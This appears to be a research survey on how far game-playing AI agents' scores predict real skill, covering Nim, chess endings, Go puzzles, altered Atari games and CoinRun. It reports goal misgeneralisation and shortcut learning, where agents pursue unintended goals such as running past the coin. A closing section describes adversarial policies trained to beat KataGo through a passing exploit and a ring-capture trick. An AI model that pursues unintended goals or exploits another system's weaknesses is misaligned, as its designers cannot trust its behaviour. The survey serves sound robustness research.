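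At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 percent. In the position solved above, however, it gave 97.4 percent to a losing move, taking eight counters from the heap of nine. The value network correctly evaluated that move as losing, but the search still had not found the winning move after more than four million simulations. The reported percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. It tried the move so rarely because the policy network gave it a low probability and the first try presumably returned a bad evaluation, since a good one would have led to more visits.

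Search could sometimes correct the policy network's mistakes. In one six-heap position, the network's top four choices all lost, but the program settled on the only winning move within 65,536 simulations.

On seven heaps, the program could not find a winning move from the position where all its training games began. It gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 legal moves, and its evaluations were close to zero. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15 and 0.65 percent of the visits, less than the 2 percent each would get from an even split. (Zhou and Riis misidentify the third, which is to take three counters from the heap of nine, not seven.) The program's rating had risen anyway because it measured success against earlier versions that also played Nim badly.

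### Why parity is hard to learn from self-play

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column of binary digits, meaning whether the column contains an odd or even number of ones. If even one digit in a column is hidden, the others give no information about the parity. In chess or Go, by contrast, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead.

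This matters because networks learn through many small corrections. They usually begin with rough rules that are right more often than not, such as "the side with more pieces tends to win", and then refine them. Parity has no such rough rule, because a network that uses all but one of the digits does no better than chance.

Self-play makes the problem worse by producing incorrect labels. If a player wins from a lost position because the opponent blunders, the position is recorded as a win in the training data. Such errors are common early in training, when both sides play badly. In separate experiments from 2023, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels left a network guessing the parity of strings of moderate length. A weak network misdirects the search, which then produces poor games for the network to learn from.

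### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis use a Nim board to show how a program can be a champion from the standard start without being an expert in every position. The board has one heap of two counters and many single-counter heaps, say 100.

The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. This leaves 100 single counters, and each move can only remove one. The opponent moves next, so the first player takes the last counter whatever either of them does. With an odd number of single heaps, the first player wins by taking one counter from the larger heap instead. Either way, a program can win on one such board when it moves first by memorising a single move.

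An expert also has to play well when some of the single heaps are gone but the larger heap remains. The right move then depends on whether the number of remaining single heaps is odd or even, which is a parity problem with up to 100 digits. The champion never faces this problem from the standard starting position, because its first move settles the game. It could win every game from that position even if it could only guess the right move from a different start.

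Zhou and Riis think it plausible, though they offer no proof, that in some games every champion is also an expert. Their reason is that a player can't always keep the opponent from leading the game into unfamiliar positions. If they are right, a record of wins from the standard start is better evidence of general skill in games where opponents have more control over which positions arise.

### Connect Four and Chomp

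Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how much worse programs play in positions that don't come from their own games. They used Connect Four and Chomp, which have exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing squares from a rectangular grid. Each move removes a square and every square below it and to its right, and the player who takes the top left square loses.

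The researchers trained some programs in the usual AlphaZero way. For the others, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the policy network for giving high probability to the solver's moves. This term did not change the search, and the programs did not use the solver during play. The table shows how often each program chose one of the solver's best moves, both in 60 games against itself and in positions reached by random moves.

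| | Connect Four | Chomp 9×10 | Chomp 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own games, usual training | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Own games, solver's help | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Random positions, usual training | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Random positions, solver's help | 77% | 100% | 83% |

On all three boards, the programs trained the usual way did worse in random positions than in their own games. Each sample has only 34 to 56 scored positions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. These programs never played a perfect game, and in Chomp their first move was always a mistake.

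The program trained with the solver's help on 10×11 Chomp is close to being a champion but is not an expert. It played 60 perfect games, choosing correctly on all 793 scored moves, but got 6 of 35 random positions wrong. It played these games only against itself, so they do not prove that it would beat every opponent. On 9×10, by contrast, the helped program played only 34 of 60 games perfectly but made no mistakes in the random positions.

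Chomp also shows that board size can be a poor measure of difficulty. With the usual training, Kong and colleagues' programs made every winning move in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Square boards have an easy winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving an L with two equal arms, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The recorded moves follow this method exactly. The method fails on a 9×10 board, even though it has fewer squares than a 10×10 board, because the arms would be unequal. In Hex, by contrast, the computing needed for perfect play rose smoothly with board size.

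The Connect Four scores are not as bad as they look. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as wrong. The programs also trained for only 20 rounds of 700 games each, while Neumann and Gros's largest Connect Four networks came close to optimal play. Kong and colleagues describe their programs as strong, but they scored the programs' moves and did not test the programs in matches against outside opponents.

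They also measured how often players made the errors that produce incorrect labels. In Connect Four games between copies of a program with the usual training, the player to move won from 14.4 percent of the positions that the solver marked as lost. In Chomp this happened in only 3 to 4 percent of lost positions, although the programs chose worse moves there. In two of the three settings, the solver's help raised this rate even though it improved the choice of moves. Wrong labels therefore do occur, but they do not explain the failures by themselves.

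### Chess endings

The results for chess endings are much more favourable. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on all the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, including kings. They left out positions in which every move gives the same result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

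They compared a weak network from early in training (self-play rating 1717) with a strong one (3062). Their counts give the following error rates over about 20.6 million four-piece positions.

| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake per 29,000 positions and played all the three-piece endings perfectly. The network with the higher rating also made fewer mistakes in every four-piece ending, so here the rating predicted better play in positions a normal game might never reach.

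Much of this accuracy depends on the search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a similar result in a game that ends in a tie when both sides play perfectly. An AlphaZero program soon played strongly against a perfect opponent but was much weaker when it had to choose moves with its policy network alone.

A small search can also make play worse. In one pawn ending, Leela's policy network ranked the winning move first, but the search returned a drawing move and did not settle on the win until about 2,700 simulations. Deeper search eventually corrected the mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined in detail, unlike the mistake in the five-heap Nim position.

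Error rates were also higher than the low average in some groups of positions. When one side has a queen and the other a rook, the strong network on its own made mistakes in 0.15 percent of winning positions but 2 percent of drawn ones. Only 3.4 percent of positions in that ending are draws. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found higher error rates in groups with fewer positions. This fits Neumann and Gros's finding that networks do best on the positions they see most often, although Haque and colleagues did not count how often each group appeared in Leela's training.

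The ranking of two programs can also change from one ending to another. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) matched the two engines at an Elo rating of 2850 and then compared their networks without search. The table gives the networks' error rates in winning positions. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

| Ending | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
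| Rook against rook | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook against pawn | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen against pawn | 0.46% | 0.82% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | 4.34% | 3.36% |

The engines had similar error rates across all the winning positions in the study, 1.47 percent for Stockfish and 1.32 percent for Leela. But Leela made about a seventh as many mistakes as Stockfish with rook against rook, and more than four times as many with queen and rook against pawn. Part of the difference may come from testing the networks without search, because Stockfish's designers built its small, fast network to work with one. When Sadmine and colleagues added a 400-position search in four groups of positions where Leela had been ahead, both engines improved and the gap narrowed, but Leela stayed ahead.

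### Go puzzles

Nobody has solved Go on a full 19×19 board, but programs can exactly solve some endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on puzzles of this kind. White moves first in each puzzle and can win by half a point.

On 22 difficult puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58 percent of the time without search and 74 percent with 100 visits. With 100 visits, it scored 98.3 percent on 126 positions taken from perfect games that began with some of these puzzles. These positions were easier, partly because they had more winning moves and fewer unsettled battles.

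A player with a low error rate per move can still lose games. A player who is right on 98.3 percent of moves gets six in a row right only about 90 percent of the time. When KataGo played the solver from the perfect-game positions, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of games.

More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the number of visits from 100 to 102,400. In one puzzle, KataGo gave almost all its visits after the first 25,600 to a losing move. These puzzles are unusually hard because many moves are nearly equal in value and there are no points to spare, so the results are weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. They do show that KataGo can beat professionals without being able to work out every close endgame.

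### Is Nim a special case?

Nim is an unusual game, so the failure there might reflect parity, or one particular network, more than a weakness of AlphaZero-style programs in general. Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on five heaps to identify the cause.

One experiment replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for every position. The table reached about 80 percent accuracy on moves, roughly twice the network's figure, so the training procedure could work on a board of this size. But the program had failed most badly on seven heaps. If each training round contained 100 games of about 16 moves, 500 rounds would produce 800,000 positions, little more than one for each possible position on the seven-heap board, so a table would probably do badly there too. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the seven-heap program failed because of parity or because it had too little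 data.

In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The same kind of network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. However, that strategy is always to take one counter from one of your own heaps, so the new rules removed much more than the parity problem.

A different network might well do better. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that theirs treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although order makes no difference in Nim, and they did not try networks that ignore it. In 2024 Riis proposed showing the network several recent positions instead of one, so it could work from changes in heap sizes. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp with three positions. The share of correct moves in the program's own games fell from 60.9 to 48.3 percent on the 9×10 board and hardly changed on the 10×11 board. They suggest that recent positions are less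 useful in Chomp because a single move can remove a whole block of squares. Their result does not show whether the method works for Nim.

Kong and colleagues' other experiment weakens the claim that networks cannot represent good play in impartial games. In Chomp, which is impartial, the same network that failed with ordinary self-play became nearly perfect with the solver's help. The network could therefore represent the right moves, which suggests that the training signal was the main problem in Chomp. This does not settle the question for Nim.

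So the evidence does not establish a fundamental limit on AlphaZero-style programs. But whatever the cause, a program's rating in seven-heap Nim rose while its choice of moves stayed close to random. The Go puzzles also show that strong players can make mistakes in games that do not depend on parity. The gap from perfect play ranges from one mistake in 29,000 positions in small chess endings to near-random play in Nim.

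### Beyond solved games

All these tests need an exact solver, which limits them to small games and the last stages of larger ones. Success there may not carry over to fuller boards. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after examining 60 million positions, 92.5 percent of which followed from the same first move. The error rates also depend on how researchers choose positions. An average over a tablebase counts every legal position equally, including many that no sensible game would reach, so it doesn't measure how often a program errs in actual games.

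Researchers can still find some errors in unsolved games by looking for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests of Leela on pairs of positions that must have the same value under perfect play. One test compares Leela's evaluations of a position and its mirror image, and another compares its evaluations before and after a forced move. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct value. But if Leela makes the same mistake in both positions, the test will miss it.

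## Video-game agents on altered games and new levels

Most video games have no solver that could mark each move right or wrong, so researchers compare a program's scores on different versions of a game. In a zero-shot transfer test, they measure a trained program's score on the usual version, change one feature of the game, and measure the score again without further training. Because the program is the same both times, a large and repeatable difference in score must come from the change to the game.

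Reinforcement-learning researchers call game-playing programs agents, and have tested them mostly on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software package from 2013, runs these games on modern computers and is still a standard test. Studies usually report one score per game, on the same version that the agent trained on.

### Sticky actions, game modes and new levels

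The early Atari tests had almost no randomness, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising one long sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. In 2018 Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to prevent this. At each step, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25 percent, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent has to respond to what happens, although the game itself stays the same.

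Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, also changed the games, using the modes and difficulty settings that the original developers had built into the cartridges. They tested DQN, a network that estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, and found that it generalised poorly from one setting to another. The researchers did not invent these settings, so they could not have designed them to make agents look bad. But some settings make a game harder, so a lower score could reflect either poor generalisation or the added difficulty.

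New levels of the same game avoid part of this problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others of the same kind.

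The score on new levels rises with the number of training levels. Agents that trained on a few hundred levels played those well and new ones much worse. The gap between the two scores was still substantial below about 4,000 training levels, and a smaller gap remained at 16,000. With enough levels and training time, agents played almost optimally on every level the generator could produce. In 2020 Cobbe and colleagues extended the design to 16 games in a benchmark called Procgen. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

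A high score on 100 levels is weak evidence of how an agent will do on the next 100, while a high score on 10,000 is fairly good evidence. This holds only for levels from the same generator. CoinRun always put the coin at the right end, so testing an agent on any number of its levels could not show what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

### Editing a game's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold data such as the positions and colours of objects and the number of lives left. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool of the same name that overwrites some of these bytes while the game runs. For example, it can freeze an enemy by writing the same position into memory at every step, or remove the enemy.

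HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kangaroo, a game of climbing between floors. HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the cartridge's code. Many HackAtari variants therefore remove something from a game.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the tool to test agents on 17 games. The agents trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. They then played 30 episodes of each original and each variant. The scores below are averages over the middle half of those episodes, so that a few unusual episodes don't dominate.

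Most earlier tests made games harder, so a lower score did not necessarily mean that the agent had learned the wrong thing. Delfosse and colleagues mostly made games easier or changed only their appearance. A player who understands a game should do at least as well on an easier version, so a large drop suggests that the agent relied on something that happened to work in the original, which researchers call shortcut learning.

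An agent playing Pong can rely on a shortcut that goes unnoticed in the standard game. Two players bat a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the agent can work out where the ball is from the opponent's paddle. In the "lazy enemy" variant, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the opponent easier to beat, and it leaves the agent's own task unchanged.

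An agent trained with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the agent's choice of actions in small steps, won the original game by an average of 18 points but lost the variant by 15. The worst possible result is a loss by 21. The problem showed up only on the altered game. On a poster about the same work, Delfosse and colleagues point out that on the original game the agent had a near-perfect score, sensible actions and plausible importance maps, which are images that highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision.

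To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues first subtract the score of a player who presses buttons at random:

performance change = (new lead over random play − old lead over random play) / size of the old lead

Random play loses by 20.6 points on both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over random play shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, so PPO's performance change is −33/38.6, or −85 percent. A value of −100 percent means the agent does no better than random play.

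### Falling agents and improving people

The main comparison covers one variant of each of 15 games. The table shows scores on the original games and the variants for PPO, IMPALA (a method designed to train on many machines at once) and human participants.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
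| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in easier places | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| StarGunner, mountains removed | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

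Every algorithm's average score fell in the study. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, PPO's average fell by 1.2, those of DQN and three later versions of it fell by between 1.0 and 1.4, and IMPALA's fell by 0.5.

On the variants, IMPALA lost more than half its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games. Its average stayed above the human reference, but it outscored the participants in only 5 of the variants, compared with 12 of the original games. In some of those 5, it won by a huge margin. PPO went from 12 games to 2. So a program's ranking against people on the original games predicts very little about its ranking on these variants.

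The programs' rankings also changed. PPO beat IMPALA on the original versions of Pong and Breakout but lost to it on both variants. Freeway, in which a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road, is a clear example of changed rankings that includes all six programs. MDQN, C51 and i-DQN are the later versions of DQN.

| Freeway version | DQN | MDQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
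| Original | 27 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Cars stopped at the edge of the screen | 6 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 39 | 11 |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 |

The agents' scores on the original game are within seven points of each other. With the cars stopped at the edge, the scores range from 0 to 40, and three agents do better than before. With the cars stopped elsewhere, most of the agents hardly ever get across, including MDQN, which scored 40 on the first variant. Of the two variants, IMPALA does well only on the second. The two changes sound almost the same, but a researcher who tried just one would have reached very different conclusions about MDQN and IMPALA depending on which one it was. As with the networks that Fujita trained on small Gomoku boards, agents with nearly equal scores in the configuration they were trained on performed very differently in others.

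The human scores help show whether an altered game was harder or left no way to score, either of which could explain an agent's low score. People scored well in Kangaroo and Seaquest without the enemies, so points were still available there. With the random-play score subtracted, human scores rose by more than half in 11 of the 15 games and by about 30 percent in two others. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and by 37 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. The drop in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the new level is harder, so the agents' losses there are weaker evidence that they relied on a shortcut.

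The human study has some weaknesses. Everyone practised on the original game for up to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with scoring, and only then played the variant. Nobody played the original twice as a control, so part of the improvement could be practice. Practice could easily explain the rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout, but it is a less likely explanation for a fivefold rise in Frostbite. The groups were also small, with eight or nine people per game. (The paper is inconsistent about its totals. It gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another, and both 30 and 32 variants, though its tables list 32.)

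The participants were also beginners. They lost Pong by 15 points on average, whereas a published expert score is a win by about 15. The study is therefore better for comparing the direction of change in people and agents than for comparing their skill.

The performance measure is unreliable in Bowling because it divides by the agent's lead over random play on the original game, and PPO's lead there is only about 4 points (67 against 63). On the variant, PPO's score rises to 80 but random play's rises to 90, so the formula gives a change of −369 percent. Bowling is also one of the ten games in which IMPALA lost more than half its lead, although its raw score rose from 45 to 62.

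Asterix has a similar problem in the other direction. When the character turns into Obelix, random play scores nine times as much, presumably because each object is worth more. Part of IMPALA's 7,064 percent improvement there therefore comes from the change in scoring rather than from better play. The falls to zero in other games do not depend on the formula.

### Objects instead of pixels

One explanation for these failures is that the agents learn from raw pixels, so a familiar object can look new when its colour changes. Recolouring just the paddle and the ball in Breakout lowered the score from 391 points to 4. When HackAtari coloured all the bricks red instead, PPO scored 413.

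Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried to solve this by hiding everything on the screen except the objects that matter for the game. They reported that this made agents more robust to new disturbances. Delfosse and colleagues ran agents of this kind on the HackAtari variants, along with agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture.

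An agent given only black-and-white masks of the objects handled colour changes very well. It scored 259 on the original Breakout and 256 with a red paddle and ball. In Boxing, its score stayed at 96 when the player's character turned red, while PPO's fell from 99 to −1.

Object-based designs helped less with changes to how a game works. All six scored zero in Kangaroo without dangers and in Seaquest without enemies, as did PPO. An agent that recognises every object on the screen can still have learned the wrong way to respond to them. In Pong, most of the object-based agents still beat the lazy enemy, but one was given a plain list of object positions, and its score fell from 19 to −20.

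The most stable design was SCoBots, which bases its decisions on explicit relations between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. It lost less than 30 percent of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But its original scores were often low. It scored 21 in Breakout and 116 in Amidar, a maze game, compared with 391 and 1,052 for PPO. In Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, where its original scores were respectable, it lost nearly all of its score. The results table also gives SCoBots the same scores and error ranges for Boxing and for two versions of Bowling, so one set may be a copying error.

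Two other studies looked at misleading visual cues. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of DQN built around cause and effect, which outscored ordinary versions in 12 Atari games with parts of the screen hidden. This supports the idea that the learning method matters, but the method was designed for games masked in this way. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers measured how much agents attended to particular objects during training, then recoloured parts of Breakout to see how attention related to robustness. They repeated the colour test every million training steps on ten agents for each of four algorithms, so their results depend much less on a single lucky agent than those of most similar comparisons.

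### The same games rebuilt

The 2026 *JAXtari* study comes from the same group as HackAtari. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics cards and to let researchers edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell on most variants and rarely improved.

These results extend the earlier finding to many more kinds of change, but they are harder to interpret. Some of the available variants make a game harder, for example by shrinking the paddle in Breakout or doubling the enemies' speed in Beam Rider, a space shooter. Others change the goal, for example by penalising the agent for shooting. A lower score on one of these variants may not mean that the agent relied on a shortcut. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues themselves warn that some modifications are not meaningful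 tests of generalisation, and they recommend reporting changes in appearance, rules, rewards and difficulty separately. The agents in the 2025 study also trained for only 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the usual amount.

New agents trained on the rebuilt games had much the same learning curves as agents trained on the originals, and they found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. According to the study, an agent trained on the original can't simply be moved to the copy without retraining, because small differences in timing or in the random numbers throw it off. The study reports no scores for such a transfer. If the claim is right, an agent needs retraining even for a faithful copy of its game, although the same training method works on both.

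### Running past the coin

In the Atari tests, a low score on a variant usually doesn't show whether the agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose. CoinRun makes it possible to tell. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the right end, then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

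The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often missed the coin and kept running to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had always led to the same actions and the same reward, and the agents had learned the second goal. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities on a new configuration but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

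The score alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 percent. Many coins lie on the way to the end, so an agent picks them up in passing. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

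Di Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check with an invisible coin, to see how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it anyway. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have weakly influenced where they went. Most of their score still came from running to the right.

Kangaroo may be an Atari example of the same thing. In the game, a mother kangaroo climbs up to rescue her baby, but punching monkeys on the way also earns points. *JAXtari* describes agents that overfit to punching the monkeys on the first floor. PPO scored 13,525 points on the original game, more than four times a published expert score, and zero once the monkeys were removed. The agent was very successful by the game's own rules, but its score doesn't show that it could climb to the top.

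### Were the agents ever asked to generalise?

One objection to all these tests is that the agents trained on only one version of each game. In the original Pong, watching the opponent's paddle works every time, so nothing in 200 million frames could have taught the agent to rely on the ball instead. On this view, the results show that the training data was poorly chosen, not that the learning methods can't do better.

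The objection is right about the methods, but the original score is still a poor predictor, because the trained agent fails on the variant whatever the cause. An agent's Pong score against the usual opponent doesn't show whether it can play against a slightly different one.

A related complaint about the comparison with people is that the participants had less than an hour of practice on each game but a lifetime of experience with balls, ladders and enemies. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), researchers altered a game so that this kind of knowledge no longer helped, and in one case the time people needed to finish rose from 2 minutes to over 20. In most HackAtari variants, this knowledge still helps. A red ball still looks like a ball, and a road with stopped cars still looks safe to cross. People may do well on the variants because their earlier training was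 much more varied, so their results don't show that they learn better from the game itself.

Experiments with varied training support this explanation. Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents became less likely to run past the coin as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even limited variety can be enough, as agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

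How well an agent handles an altered game depends more on what varied in its training than on how much training data it had. The agent in the 2023 *CoinRun* paper trained on 100,000 different levels, far more than an agent needs to play new levels well, but it did not learn the intended goal because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Tan and Motani's tic-tac-toe program failed for the same reason when they moved a brick that had been in the centre throughout training.

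Further training after the change can also help. In the 2023 paper, an algorithm called ACE kept training on levels with moved coins, without reward labels, and learned to go for the coin. Like fine-tuning, this is not zero-shot transfer.

There is less evidence that varied training helps in Atari games. *JAXtari* lets researchers randomly change a game's rules and appearance throughout training with almost no extra computation. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for shortcuts, but they report no experiment that tests it. An agent trained with balls of every colour would probably handle a red one, but it is unclear whether such training would help when the opponent stops moving.

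## Opponents and positions chosen to make a strong program fail

The researchers who altered Atari games chose by hand which features to change, so they could find only the failures they thought to look for. Other researchers keep the program unchanged and use a computer to search for the opponent or starting position that produces its worst result. This search tests how far a program's worst result can fall below its average, but it does not estimate typical performance.

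### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees each player a certain average result, called the minimax value. A player's exploitability is how far above that value the best possible opponent can get:

exploitability of P = best average result any opponent can get against P − minimax value

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the minimax value is 0, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against anyone. If P picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.25 points. P's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

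A less skilful opponent might pick paper half the time and rock half the time. Rock only breaks even against P, so this opponent averages 0.125, which proves that P's exploitability is at least 0.125. Every attack on a program gives only a lower bound of this kind. A failed attack therefore proves very little, because a better one may exist.

If two perfect Go players take each colour equally often, each scores 50 percent. If an opponent beats a program in 97 percent of games with colours split the same way, the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

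Exact values are available only for fairly small games. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier ways of finding lower bounds in larger games. One is Lisý and Bowling's local best response (2017), which uses search to find lower bounds in some versions of poker. It looks for a good reply to the decision at hand instead of a best strategy for the whole game. It relies on rules of thumb about poker, so it does not carry over to Go.

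In 2022 Timbers and colleagues trained a program to exploit a copy of AlphaZero at Go. The exploiting program won 90 percent of its games when AlphaZero used no search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. That copy of AlphaZero never played people, and estimates of its strength range from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman. The result therefore did not rule out that a clearly superhuman program would be safe from this kind of exploitation.

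### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested that idea on KataGo. They trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat a frozen KataGo network. The adversary needs about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's network to evaluate a position. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

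The training followed AlphaZero's design with a few changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it. It also used KataGo's policy network to predict the opponent's replies, whereas an AlphaZero-style program normally uses its own.

A new adversary network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and have no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. After reaching the strongest version, they gradually increased that version's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move.

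The researchers first found a weakness in how KataGo ends games. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered elsewhere, where KataGo was far ahead by normal standards. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. But under the computer rules KataGo was trained and configured to use, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, so the adversary passed too and won. It won 99.9 percent of its games this way. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

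The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points beside it, until one move captures the whole ring and decides the game.

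A person can easily prevent this. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) point out that KataGo could capture the small group inside the ring first. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find a move that saves the ring. But KataGo usually estimates its winning chances at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

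The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### How much search helps

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games, against the unpatched KataGo.

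| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only a few hundred visits to play better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Each of the last two rows is based on only 50 games, so the difference between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, but the fall from 97 percent is too large to be chance.

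Based on Elo ratings, the win rate should have fallen well below 82 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that fifty times as much search adds about 830 points to KataGo's rating. On that trend, going from 4,096 to 1 million visits adds about 1,170 points, which should cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 97 percent to about 4 percent. Extra search may add less at such high settings, but the gap between 4 and 82 percent is large.

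More search helps KataGo detect the trap. An expert on the team picked ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and identified the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

But the adversary had also trained against deeper search. In a sample of games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the losing mistake, compared with 6.4 in games with much less search. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

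The attack's success also depends on board size. The adversary trained on every size from 7×7 to 19×19, but it beat KataGo only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which it builds a ring. Games against this adversary on 9×9 would not have revealed KataGo's weakness on 19×19. They also do not show that KataGo is safe on 9×9, since another opponent might find a different weakness there.

### From one program to others

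Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs that had learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Any wins are surprising, because even the best humans almost never beat these programs. But the low win rates suggest that the weakness is mostly specific to KataGo.

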